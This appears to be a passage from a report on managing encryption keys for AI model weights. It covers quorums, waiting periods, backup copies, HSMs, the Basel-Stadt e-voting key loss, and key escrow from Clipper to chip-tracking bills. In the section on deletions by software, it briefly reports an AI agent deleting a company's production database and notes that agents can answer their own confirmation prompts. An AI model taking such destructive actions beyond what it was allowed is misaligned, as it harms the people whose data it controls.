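They report that two such passwords reduce the failure rate from 2% to 0.6%, but their figures imply a larger reduction. The owner is locked out only after losing at least one good key (a 1.99% chance) and forgetting every password. Adding the 0.01% chance that both good keys leak gives a failure rate of 0.6% with one password and 0.19% with two.

The failure rate depends heavily on whether the passwords leak, since a thief needs only one of them. If each also had a 1% chance of leaking, the rate would be 1.6% with one password and 2.2% with two, which is worse than having none. A developer should be very wary of letting one memorised password unlock the weights of a frontier model.

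Answers to security questions, such as the name of a first pet, are easy to leak but hard to lose. Online services once accepted these answers in place of a password, which made break-ins easier. Mouallem and Eyal instead require them in addition to half of the good keys, which is safer against theft. An owner with two good keys would need either one of them plus the answers. Using two answers this way, each with a 30% chance of leaking, reduces the failure rate about tenfold.

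An AI developer could apply this by requiring holders to be in a particular building or use a company laptop when they present their shares. An intruder who got into the building or obtained a laptop would still need the shares. But if the developer could lose access to the building or laptop, the extra requirement would bring back the problem of unanimity, where a single loss can lock everyone out.

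### Waiting periods and the right to object

If messages can be delayed indefinitely, no rule dominates another, because when only an attacker's messages have arrived, there is no way to tell whether the owner is absent or their messages are just late. This changes if the owner reliably responds within a known time. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) gives the example of a bank that emails a customer about a transfer and allows time to cancel it.

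Suppose a key service receives a request from someone with one share, notifies all the holders and waits 30 days. Anyone may present shares during that time. The service then decides in favor of whoever has more, breaking ties by a fixed order of priority. With three shares, this scheme succeeds in 28 of the 64 scenarios, including all those in which 1-of-3, 2-of-3 or 3-of-3 would succeed.

No mechanism can succeed in more than 28 of the 64 scenarios. In eight, the owner and the attacker have the same shares, so a mechanism cannot distinguish them. The other 56 form 28 pairs in which the owner's and attacker's shares are swapped, and a mechanism can succeed in only one scenario of each pair. An earlier version of the work, Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2022), reports three types of mechanism that reach the upper limit for any number of credentials, and shows that no other types are maximally secure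 for up to three credentials.

Adding a waiting period can greatly reduce the chance of failure. If each of three shares has a 1% chance of loss and a 1% chance of leaking, an ordinary 2-of-3 rule fails about 0.06% of the time. The rule with a waiting period fails only if every share has been lost or leaked, which has a probability of 0.02³, or 0.0008%.

But this assumes that the holders never miss a notice. If they missed 1% of notices, a thief with even one share would sometimes succeed, and the failure rate would rise to about 0.03%. That would still be half the ordinary rule's rate, but the advantage would shrink from 75-fold to twofold. Holders might miss a notice because they are on holiday, because it looks like spam, or because the thief has blocked their email.

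A more cautious design keeps the usual quorum for immediate use and allows a smaller one after a delay. Under 3-of-5, for example, two holders might be able to use the key after 30 days if nobody objects. If each share has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, and holders miss 1% of the notices that a delayed request has been made, the delayed option reduces the chance of losing the key about 200-fold and roughly doubles the chance of theft, to around 0.002%. It would not protect against an event that destroyed every share.

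Cryptocurrency vaults use similar delays. In the Phoenix vault of Kirstein and colleagues, everyday keys can request withdrawals, and more closely guarded keys can cancel them and add or remove everyday keys. An owner who loses the everyday keys can create new ones with a guarded key, and one who loses the guarded keys can still withdraw the money and start again. Owners are locked out only if they lose every key of both kinds.

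If a thief gets a guarded key, the owner and the thief can cancel each other's withdrawals indefinitely. The design by Kirstein and colleagues also lets either side lock the vault until a chosen date. Anyone with a guarded key can postpone that date but not bring it forward, so the thief can be kept from the contents only by keeping the owner from them too. An AI developer should expect the same stalemate if one share is enough to object. Requiring two shares makes sabotage harder but increases the chance that a legitimate objection fails for lack of a second share.

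An owner can even recover an account with no key at all. *Reactive Key Loss Protection in Blockchains*, by Blackshear et al., describes a method in which someone who claims an account has to wait out a time lock, and an owner who still has the key can use it to object. Only the owner knows for certain whether the key is lost, so a thief who makes a false claim risks discovery, while an honest claimant does not. The method fails if the owner is dead or not paying attention.

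All these arrangements need a machine that controls the key and enforces the delay. Under Shamir's scheme, two people who hold enough shares of a weight-decryption key between them can rebuild it in seconds without anyone else being notified, so a developer that wants a right to object has to keep the key in an HSM or key service. A 30-day wait may be acceptable for approving retraining, but not for stopping a model.

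### What the models assume about holders

Mouallem and Eyal knew of no public statistics on how often people lose keys or let them leak, so they tried several combinations of rates. *SoK: Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) compared 77 papers on key recovery and found that only three included user studies. The 1% used above is therefore only an illustration. A developer could try 0.1%, 1% and 5% and prefer a quorum that does reasonably well at all three.

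The models also don't cover what happens after the owner gets in, and a recovery can leave new weaknesses. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues distinguish between restoring the original secret and restoring control by other means, such as registering a new key. Holders who rebuild a key on an ordinary laptop during an emergency recover the original secret, but it may have leaked. They should then re-encrypt whatever it protected under a new key and split the new key into shares.

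The assumption of one owner and one attacker is perhaps the least realistic. The people who hold an AI developer's keys are employees with their own interests and managers, and any rightful holder might also be a thief. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees often just press the buttons they are told to, which does little to protect voters from a curious administrator.

If all five key holders report to one executive, that executive might be able to order any three of them to use the key, so a 3-of-5 quorum would protect against that person little better than a single key. The developer would get more protection by spreading the same five shares across departments so that no single executive can instruct or dismiss more than two of the holders.

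## Keeping copies of keys and weights, and slowing their deletion

A quorum sets how many people must take part, and each of them needs a readable key or share, so the usual precaution is to keep spare copies. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not open its electronic ballot box even though it had spare copies of its passwords.

### The votes Basel-Stadt could not count

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had let some people vote online since 2023. By March 2026, about 10,300 citizens living abroad and 30 voters with disabilities could do so, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). Swiss Post, the national postal company, supplies the voting system, but the canton keeps the secrets needed to decrypt its votes.

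Those secrets were two passwords, one for an administrative board and one for an electoral board. The system uses both passwords to generate the keys for encrypting and decrypting votes, according to the cantonal chancellery's rules for voting equipment (Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt, *Hardware und Infrastruktur*, 2025). Different people keep the two passwords so nobody can combine them before the count.

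Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in Swiss Post's system, describes how the software uses board members' passwords. During setup, it computes a key pair from the passwords and then wipes them from memory. Encrypting votes takes only the public key, so a canton that loses a password after setup can go on collecting votes without noticing. At the count, board members enter the passwords again and the software recomputes the private key.

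In April 2026 the four cantons that had been running trials reviewed how they looked after these passwords. Under their standard procedure, each password has 50 characters, too many to expect anyone to memorise. Staff store each one on three USB sticks that open with a PIN and erase themselves after ten wrong attempts. They also run a trial decryption at setup, which confirms that the passwords work but doesn't necessarily test the spare sticks, because it needs only one readable stick per password.

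On March 5, three days before a national referendum, Basel-Stadt found during a preparatory step that it might be unable to decrypt its online votes. The canton told the Federal Chancellery that day and the public on the afternoon of March 6. Marco Greiner, the government's spokesperson, told Swissinfo that staff had tried three sticks with the correct code and none had worked, although some of those present had done this countless times. On the evening of March 7, the canton announced that every attempt had failed. It could not access one of the two passwords, and decryption required both.

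Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the ballot box held about 1,800 votes when the canton first announced the problem. The final count was 2,048, so roughly 250 more votes went into a box that officials already expected to be unable to open. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), Luca Urgese, a member of the cantonal parliament, asked the government why it had not closed the online channel or added a warning. An AI developer should likewise switch its backup software to another key as soon as a test decryption fails.

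The missing votes did not change the result of the referendum. But a voter living in Alsace complained, and on March 17 the cantonal government agreed that it had violated her political rights. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reports that the Federal Supreme Court later declared her appeal inadmissible because she had already obtained the finding she asked for. The canton suspended online voting until the end of 2026. A motion in the cantonal parliament, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (2026), points out that voters with impaired sight cannot vote without help during the suspension.

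### Two investigations and no published cause

The canton commissioned an external investigation, and the public prosecutor opened a criminal one. The prosecutor's digital crime specialists found signs that raised an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, according to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*. An initial suspicion is grounds for investigating, well short of a finding that anyone tampered with the sticks. Earlier, on March 6, the canton had said it had no indications of manipulation by third parties. Neither investigation appears to have published a cause by the end of November.

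Reversemode guesses that someone with physical access typed wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, because three sticks would not all fail at once. Three unrelated faults at the same time would indeed be very unlikely.

But the faults may have been related. Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt names only one current model of PIN-protected stick, from Kingston's DataTraveler range, so a design flaw, a bad batch or a handling mistake could have affected all three sticks. Three failures at once are consistent with any of these causes or with sabotage.

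Public accounts differ on how many sticks failed. The Federal Chancellery's statement mentioned a single storage device, and Urgese asked the government which version was right. Reversemode supposes that the three sticks held the passwords of different board members. The standard procedure is three sticks per password, so it seems more likely that each held a copy of the same password.

### An extra copy in the safe

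The remedy was to keep an extra copy of the password on an offline computer in the safe. The copy makes the password easier to recover but slightly less secret, because a thief has one more place to look.

Kanton Graubünden, which also offers online voting, lists in its risk register the risk that one person might know both of the passwords that together restore the ballot box's private key. The canton classes this as a threat to ballot secrecy and to the rule against learning partial results early.

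Suppose each copy of a password has a 5% chance of becoming unreadable and a 0.1% chance of being copied by a thief, and that all these events are independent. With three copies of each password, the chance of losing at least one of the two passwords is about 0.025%. A fourth copy of each reduces it to about 0.00125%. A thief needs a copy of each password, and the chance of getting both rises from about nine in a million to 16 in a million. For an election, the lower risk of loss seems worth the higher risk of theft.

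Storing the extra copies of both passwords on the same computer would be much worse. A thief who got into that computer could rebuild the private key, and the chance of theft would be about 0.1%, more than 100 times as high as before. Storing each password's copy on a separate computer, in separate safes, would avoid this.

Basel's safe involves a similar trade-off. It opens with an eight-digit PIN, and the canton gives four digits to one group and the other four to a second group. Any member of the first group can open the safe with any member of the second, so one person's absence doesn't lock everyone out. If each group had three members and each member had a 10% chance of being away, the canton would be locked out about 0.2% of the time.

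Halving a PIN is weaker than splitting a key into proper shares, though. Someone who knows four of the eight digits has 10,000 combinations left to try, down from 100 million. At ten seconds per attempt, trying them all would take about 28 hours, unless the lock imposed a delay after wrong entries.

### How many copies of a key to keep

The same assumptions give the figures for a single key that any one copy is enough to use.

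| Copies | Chance that all are unreadable | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |

Each extra copy divides the chance of loss by 20 but adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of theft. The reduction in the risk of loss shrinks quickly with each copy, while the added risk of theft stays almost constant, so at some point another copy does more harm than good.

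To find that point, let p be the chance of losing a copy, q the chance of a thief getting it, L the damage from losing the key and T the damage from its theft. With n copies already in place, another one is worth making if

pⁿ(1 − p) × L > q(1 − q)ⁿ × T.

The left side is the expected damage from loss that the new copy prevents, and the right side is the expected damage from theft that it adds. With the figures above, a second copy is worth making unless theft would do more than about 47 times as much damage as loss, and a third unless theft would do more than 2.4 times as much. A fourth is worth making only if loss would do at least eight times as much damage as theft.

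A developer that fears the theft of its weights much more than their loss would therefore stop at two whole copies of the key, or even one. It can do much better by copying shares of the key instead. Under a 3-of-5 quorum with one copy of each share, the same assumptions give a 0.12% chance of losing the key and a one in 100 million chance of theft. If each holder keeps two copies of their share in different places, the chance of loss falls to about one in six million, while the chance of theft rises to about one in 13 million. Both risks are then tiny, provided the copies fail independently.

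### Copies that differ from one another

Making copies that fail independently is hard, because the easiest way to make a second copy is to repeat the method used for the first. For example, someone might buy a box of identical USB sticks, set them all to the same PIN and put them in the same safe. Adding another stick of the same model doesn't reduce the risk of losing the key to a fault that affects them all, but adding a paper copy can.

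Copies can differ in medium, maker, place and holder, and each difference guards against its own kind of accident.

Flash memory, which USB sticks use, stores data as electric charge that slowly leaks away, so a stick left unused for many years may become unreadable. Paper lasts longer, and a 256-bit key is easy to print because it takes only 64 characters in hexadecimal. Printing a few extra characters computed from the key lets someone typing it in later catch a mistake. But paper burns, and anyone who sees the key can photograph it.

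Devices from different makers are less likely to share a flaw in their software or chips. Two brands may sell the same device under different labels, though, so what is inside them is worth checking.

Keeping copies far apart protects against fire and flood, and against police or creditors sealing a building. The copies also need separate means of access, because two safes in different cities share a single point of failure if one badge system controls both rooms.

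Having different people hold the copies protects against one person's death, dismissal or carelessness. The holders also need separately written instructions, because if one person listed everyone's PINs, a mistake in the list could make all the holders enter the wrong code.

For the wrapping key above an archive of retired models, a developer might end up with something like this.

| Copy | Medium | Place | Holder | What would most likely destroy it |
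|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | HSM | Main data centre | Infrastructure team | Device fault or false tamper alarm |
| Backup | Encrypted file and smart cards | Second site | Security team | Missing cards, or no compatible device |
| Last resort | 3-of-5 shares on paper | Safes in five cities | People in separate departments | Years of neglect |

No single accident on this list would affect all three copies of the key, but an administrator with authority over all of them could still deliberately destroy them.

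### Encrypted weights and their keys in separate places

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the key, so the developer can copy the encrypted files quite freely. Storing the key in the same building as the files removes most of that protection, but if the key is stored elsewhere, the developer needs two sites to survive instead of one to recover the weights.

Suppose again that the risks are independent, and that each building has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of a burglary in which the thief takes or copies everything inside.

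| Arrangement | Chance of losing access | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One building with weights and key | 1% | 1% |
| One building for the weights, one for the key | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two buildings, each with weights and key | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two buildings for the weights, two for the key | 0.02% | 0.04% |

Separating the weights from the key without adding copies makes theft 100 times less likely but roughly doubles the chance of a lockout. Compared with two buildings that each hold everything, the four-building arrangement makes theft about 50 times less likely and adds only 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a lockout.

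Two of the four places could be bank vaults or a law firm's safe instead of data centres, since two terabytes fit on a single disk and a key fits on a card.

Stolen encrypted files also remain a danger for as long as the key exists. A thief who copies an archive today can decrypt it if the key leaks ten years from now. Giving each model its own wrapping key limits the damage from a leaked key to one model.

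The encrypted files need their own checks. Files on old disks can develop errors. With the usual kind of encryption, a single wrong bit makes the software reject the whole chunk, which could be a gigabyte of weights. Staff can detect errors without the key by recording a checksum of each encrypted chunk and recomputing it every few months. They then replace any damaged chunk from another copy.

### Backing up and cloning an HSM

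An HSM normally does not reveal a key, so the key's owner can't copy it onto a USB stick as the Swiss cantons do with their passwords. Manufacturers offer two main ways to back up the key.

One way to copy a key is cloning, which sends it directly from one device to another. An administrator installs the same secret in both devices when setting them up. The first device then encrypts the key so that only a device with that secret can read it. Thales, which makes the Luna HSMs, calls a group of devices that share a secret a cloning domain. A spare set up with a different secret cannot receive the key, even if it is the same model, and correcting the mistake usually means wiping the spare and setting it up again.

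Losing the cloning secret is easy to overlook because the existing clones keep working. But nobody can add another, so the number of usable devices falls each time one breaks, until none is left.

The other way is an encrypted backup file. The HSM encrypts its keys under a backup key and exports them as a file that can be stored on any disk. Administrators usually split the backup key among several smart cards and require a quorum of them to restore it. Recovery then takes an intact file, enough cards with their PINs, and a compatible HSM. If each of these has a 2% chance of being unavailable, the backup fails about 6% of the time, which is more than someone who checked only the file might expect.

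Neither method helps if the developer forbade copying when it created the key. Many HSMs let the owner mark a key as impossible to export, and some make that choice permanent. It is therefore safest to decide how to back up a key before using it to encrypt anything.

A cluster of synchronised HSMs keeps keys available when one device fails, because another takes over within seconds. It is not a substitute for a backup, since a key that an administrator deletes by mistake may be gone from every device within seconds. At least one copy has to be stored where the cluster's commands cannot reach it.

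Cloning also conflicts with the advice to use HSMs from different makers, because these generally can't clone keys to each other. A developer can instead wrap each data key separately under two unrelated wrapping keys, one in each maker's HSM. Either HSM can then recover the data keys, and neither has to export its wrapping key. The second set of wrapped keys takes up about 80 kilobytes for two terabytes of weights.

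Wrapping the key with a second HSM weakens secrecy about as much as an extra copy would, since a thief who controls either HSM can decrypt the weights. The second wrapping also has to be done every time the developer encrypts something new. If one HSM is offline for maintenance and the software skips it without warning, only the other HSM will be able to recover the files written that day. The software should raise an alarm and finish the second wrapping later.

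### When a manufacturer ends a product

HSMs last perhaps seven to ten years, while a developer may have promised to keep a model's weights for as long as the company exists. Over 30 years, the developer would have to move the key to new devices three or four times. If each move had a 1% chance of permanently losing the key, the total risk over four moves would be almost 4%.

Manufacturers usually announce the end of a product in stages. They stop selling the device, later stop fixing its software, and finally stop repairing it. The first stage seems the most harmless, but it is the dangerous one for a backup, because once nobody can buy a compatible device, the backup file depends on the ones the owner already has.

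A spare device on a shelf helps for a while. Some HSMs need battery power to keep their keys or even their internal settings, so a spare with a flat battery may have lost them. A developer should buy spares when the manufacturer announces the end of sales, and use the extra time they provide to move the key to something newer.

Regulation can force many customers to move to new HSMs at once. NIST set September 21, 2026 as the date when certificates under FIPS 140-2, its older standard for cryptographic devices, would move to a historical list. After that date, US agencies should not buy those devices for new systems. Such deadlines push owners to retire working equipment, and a hurried team may wipe the old HSM before confirming that the new one works.

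Staff should move the key, use the new device to decrypt a real file, and only then erase the old device. The order of these steps matters more than their speed. Staatskanzlei Basel-Stadt similarly keeps the backups for each vote until officials have formally validated the result, and two people then delete them together. Tying deletion to an event is safer than setting a date, because the date can arrive before the earlier work is finished.

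Software also becomes obsolete. Basel's voting computers, for example, run a specific edition of Windows 10 and about a dozen other programs, including the password manager that generates the two passwords. An archive that has to last for decades needs copies of the programs that read it, or a description of the file format detailed enough for someone to write a new program.

### Waiting before a key is destroyed

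Copies offer little protection against an authorised command to delete them all. The main defence is to delay the deletion, which gives somebody a chance to notice the mistake.

The three largest cloud companies build a waiting period into their key management services. When a customer asks to destroy a key, the service disables it at once but keeps it for a set time, during which an authorised person can restore it. Their terms in 2025 were as follows.

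| Service | Range the customer can choose | Default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 7 to 30 days | 30 days |
| Google Cloud Key Management Service | 1 to 120 days | 30 days |
| Microsoft Azure Key Vault | 7 to 90 days | 90 days |

The waiting period prevents mistaken deletions mainly because the key stops working during it. If a live service depends on the key, the service breaks within minutes and somebody investigates. But if the key protects a retired model that nobody has opened since last year, nothing breaks, and the month passes without anyone noticing the pending deletion.

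A waiting period before deletion offers the least protection to the keys whose loss would take longest to notice. If someone opens an archive once a year, on a random day, the chance that they open it during the waiting period is about 8% for a 30-day wait, 25% for 90 days and 33% for 120 days.

The remedy is to make the waiting period before deletion longer than the gap between uses of the key. If staff test an archive key every quarter, a wait of 120 days is certain to include a test. If the service allows a wait of only 30 days, staff can first disable the key for a full quarter and schedule its destruction only if no one complains.

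Notice of a pending deletion should also go to people outside the team that requested it. That team already believes the deletion is right, so it is the least likely to object.

A waiting period is a problem when the owner has a good reason to destroy something by a certain date, such as a promise to delete personal data, but the owner can usually start early. In an emergency, disabling the key achieves most of what people want from destroying it, because the service refuses to use it for anyone. However, an intruder with enough authority can enable the key again. Disabling also doesn't protect a device that is about to be stolen, which still has to erase its keys immediately.

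### Who may destroy a key

Using a key and destroying it are separate permissions, and people who need one rarely need the other. An engineer who loads weights onto accelerators every day, for example, does not need permission to delete the wrapping key.

With an HSM or key service, a developer can set a separate rule for each action. The developer might let any one of five people disable a key, but require two of them to use it and four, from at least two departments, to destroy it. Letting one person disable a key invites sabotage, but the others can re-enable it the same day. Even that delay would be too long for a key needed to stop a model, so disabling such a key should require more people.

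Nobody should be able to shorten the wait on their own. In Microsoft's service, anyone with permission to purge keys can skip the wait unless the customer has enabled an optional setting called purge protection. This setting prevents everyone from removing a deleted key before the waiting period ends, and customers cannot turn it off once they have enabled it.

No rule can stop key holders from destroying the physical shares they keep, since any of them can burn a piece of paper. PIN-protected sticks have a similar weakness. Basel-Stadt requires two people to delete election data and two people to record each removal from the safe. But if a stick erases itself after ten wrong PINs, one person alone with three sticks could wipe them all in a few minutes with 30 wrong entries, despite the two-person rule for deletion. Nobody has established that this happened in Basel.

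If someone closes a cloud account or fails to pay its bill, the provider may eventually delete everything in it, including keys that would each need four signatures to destroy. Keeping the archive in a separate account, with a different payer and different administrators, limits that risk.

### Deletions by software

The same separation of powers should apply to software that can delete things, and AI agents make this more urgent. In 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. The provider was able to restore it only because a copy had survived.

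A confirmation prompt may make a human administrator hesitate before deleting a database, but it gives little protection against an AI agent with the right credentials, which can answer the prompt itself and carry on. A waiting period and a copy stored under credentials the agent has never had are safeguards that do not depend on the agent's judgement.

If the agent had destroyed the database's encryption key, the restored database would have been unreadable. A provider that keeps customers' deleted files for a month but destroys deleted keys at once gives much less protection than it appears to. The waiting period for deleting a key should be at least as long as the owner has to restore any file it encrypts.

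Limiting the number of deletions also helps, because faulty scripts tend to delete many things at once. If a key service let each account schedule only ten keys a day for destruction, a script would need 200 days to schedule all 2,000 of a model's data keys. A developer that regularly erases large batches of customer data would need an exception for the keys to that data, ideally in a separate account.

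The Information reported that the AI developer xAI lost training data in a deletion. A developer that has lost its weights needs such data to retrain, so no single credential should be able to delete both the weights and the data. The data is often far larger than the weights, so keeping a full second copy may be expensive. At a minimum, a developer can keep a copy, under separate credentials, of the data it could not collect again, such as human ratings and records of past experiments, and record exactly where the rest came from.

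## Whether an outside party should hold a recovery key

The copies described so far can all stay under the developer's control, but they may be of little use if the developer goes bankrupt, loses most of its key holders at once or has every office sealed by the police. In key escrow, another party holds a key, or the means to rebuild it, and releases it under set conditions. Escrow can cover these cases, but it also gives someone outside the company a way to decrypt the weights. People have argued over whether key escrow is wise since 1993, when the US government proposed it for wiretapping.

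### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a system that the police could decrypt, as Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). The government announced that system, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. Companies did not have to use it, but export rules gave them a strong incentive. US law treated encryption as a munition, and the government would not license exports of products with encryption it could not break, while products with a Clipper chip could be exported freely.

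Each chip had its own permanent key, called the unit key. The government split a copy of it into two shares, using the same bit-by-bit method as the two-person split described earlier, and gave one to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury Department.

The two telephones agreed a new session key for every call. Before they could talk, they also had to exchange a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts:

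- **Serial number:** 32 bits that identified the chip
- **Session key:** 80 bits, encrypted under the chip's unit key
- **Checksum:** 16 bits that let the receiving chip test whether the field was valid

The chip then encrypted the whole field under a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. Police who had recorded a call used the family key to decrypt the field and sent the serial number to the two agencies. The agencies returned their shares, and the police combined them to get the unit key. They used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the call. The unit key would also work on every other call that chip had encrypted.

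In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs, found a way round this by experimenting with a related device that the NSA had given him. A chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid field, but it didn't have the other chip's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key. It could check only the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try made-up fields on their own chip until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts. The other telephone would accept the fake and the call would go ahead with strong encryption, but the police would find no usable session key in the field.

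NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic aim of giving users very secure communications that the police could tap with lawful authority. It also pointed out that using the chip was voluntary, and that most Americans had minimal telephone privacy without it. But a voluntary system does little against criminals, who can buy something else. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip.

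Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. The database of keys was an attractive target for eavesdroppers, and Clipper needed special hardware while software could encrypt for almost nothing. By the end of the decade, the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules.

Clipper's flaw helped users who wanted to cheat, but an honest AI developer could also make escrow fail by accident. If it deposited an outdated key, a custodian holding that key in a sealed envelope could not tell that it no longer worked.

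### What governments wanted and what critics answered

By 1997 governments were promoting the idea as "key recovery", with private companies as well as agencies holding the keys. They argued that strong encryption would shield criminals, spies and terrorists from lawful surveillance, and that businesses also needed recovery because losing a key means losing the data. They said one system could serve both purposes.

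Eleven cryptographers and security experts, including Blaze, answered in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They did not dispute that access might help the police, but asked what risks and costs it would impose on everyone else. In a second edition a year later (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), they wrote that nobody had published a substantive reply to their technical concerns.

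They argued that any recovery system adds a second route to the data, outside the owner's control. The people who run it may be greedy or open to blackmail, and the keys they hold are valuable enough to attract serious attackers. Staff at a recovery centre would have to recognise genuine requests from more than 17,000 US law-enforcement organisations and answer within two hours, day or night, which leaves no time to investigate odd requests. Splitting each key between two agents makes theft harder but at least doubles the agents' costs.

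Abelson and colleagues also noted that someone who stole or recovered an official's signing key could use it to forge requests to the recovery system for many other keys.

Some critics of the 1997 report objected that key recovery could hardly be impractical, since companies were already developing products for it. The group replied that many of these products served narrow uses, where the owner could weigh the added risk against the benefit. An AI developer's use would also be narrow, so the developer could weigh them in the same way.

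The dispute returned in October 2014, when FBI director James Comey called for police access to encrypted data both in transit and on devices, according to MIT News. *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann 2015), written by fifteen people, many of them from the 1997 group, found that such access would do more damage than it would have twenty years earlier. Messaging services would have to stop deleting keys immediately after use, which they had begun doing so that a later theft could not expose earlier conversations. Hundreds of thousands of software developers would have to add and test new features. The keys kept for police access would also be a concentrated target, and because the police wanted rapid access, the holders could not keep them offline or split them among several people, as security engineers normally would.

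Neumann and his co-authors gave two recent examples of such targets. Many US agencies lost data in a breach of the Office of Personnel Management because they all relied on one insecure institution, and Chinese agents had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets. Neumann's group thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If people in China use a British company's messaging app, it is unclear whether the company would have to give the Chinese police access as well.

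Police predictions had also been poor. In 1992 an FBI unit wrongly warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Blaze reports that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 US wiretaps in 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting evidence. These figures are old and cover only intercepted communications. The police have a better case on locked devices. In a 2025 court document, a forensic expert at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement admitted that the agency had no tools for breaking Windows' BitLocker encryption.

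### Recovery by the owner and access by someone else

Abelson and colleagues had no objection to owners recovering their own keys, but they objected to combining this with third-party access without the owner's knowledge, because the two have almost nothing in common. An owner wants to recover only stored data that it can't reproduce, can usually wait, and wants every recovery recorded to catch fraud and mistakes. A government conducting surveillance wants all kinds of data, quickly, and needs to hide the recovery from the owner. That secrecy removes what the group considered the first line of defence against misuse, the key owner's vigilance.

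For owners, they suggested ordinary methods, such as sharing a key among several people or putting a backup in a bank's safe deposit box. They saw no legitimate reason to recover signing keys, since an owner can revoke a lost one and issue another. That claim is too strong for a root key fixed in hardware. But an outside custodian with a copy of a signing key could sign as the owner, so a developer that wants an outside spare should give the custodian a separate key and set its machines to trust both. The records would then show whether the developer or the custodian approved each file.

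A recovery key stored for the owner's benefit can still end up with the police. Many companies needed their BitLocker recovery keys after the CrowdStrike failure, and Microsoft encourages Windows users to back these keys up to its cloud. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave the FBI the keys to three laptops under a search warrant, in an investigation of alleged unemployment-benefit fraud in Guam. This was the first publicly known case. Microsoft receives about 20 requests for keys a year and cannot fulfil many of them because the users never uploaded their keys.

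Microsoft's spokesperson said that key recovery is convenient but carries a risk of unwanted access, and that customers are best placed to decide. That argument is weaker because many Windows 11 users have their keys uploaded by default. Senator Ron Wyden called it irresponsible to ship products that let a company secretly turn over its users' keys. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and one of Neumann's co-authors, said that Apple and Google manage without this ability. Some companies encrypt a user's keys before they reach the cloud so that the company can't read them, but a user who loses the secret protecting the backup is locked out again.

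The warrant worked because Microsoft could read the keys without the user's help, although no law had required it to build a way in for the FBI. A developer considering any form of escrow should therefore ask whether the custodian could use the key on its own, and whether the developer would find out if it did.

### Nvidia's objection and the chip bills

Nvidia, which makes most of the accelerators used for AI, has taken a similar position on hardware. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, the company published a denial in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. It also urged US policymakers to drop proposals to build such controls into chips.

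Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a hardware control for disabling chips remotely would be a permanent flaw and a gift to hackers, and cites Clipper as the precedent. Nvidia accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for wiping a lost phone. The company has an obvious commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off. It also says Clipper's flaws let malicious parties tamper with the software, but the flaw Blaze published let users escape wiretaps.

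The main argument is still sound, because whoever stole the key to a kill switch could shut down a developer's whole fleet. But Nvidia's claim that single-point controls are always a bad idea is awkward for any chip manufacturer, because the manufacturer's own firmware signing key is a single-point control. With firmware, though, the owner of the chips can at least choose when to install an update.

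The US bill closest to this dispute, the Chip Security Act, would require much less than a kill switch. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a way to verify whether they had been illegally diverted. On-site audits would count, as would checks in which the chip responds to a signal. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", not random or at short notice, so firms could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrived.

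In a typical signalling check, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in ten milliseconds, so a reply within that time proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that had lost its identity key could not sign the reply, even if its owner were honest, so inspectors would need a way to tell a faulty chip from a smuggled one.

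The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill by voice vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), and presented it as a way to stop the theft of American technology. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

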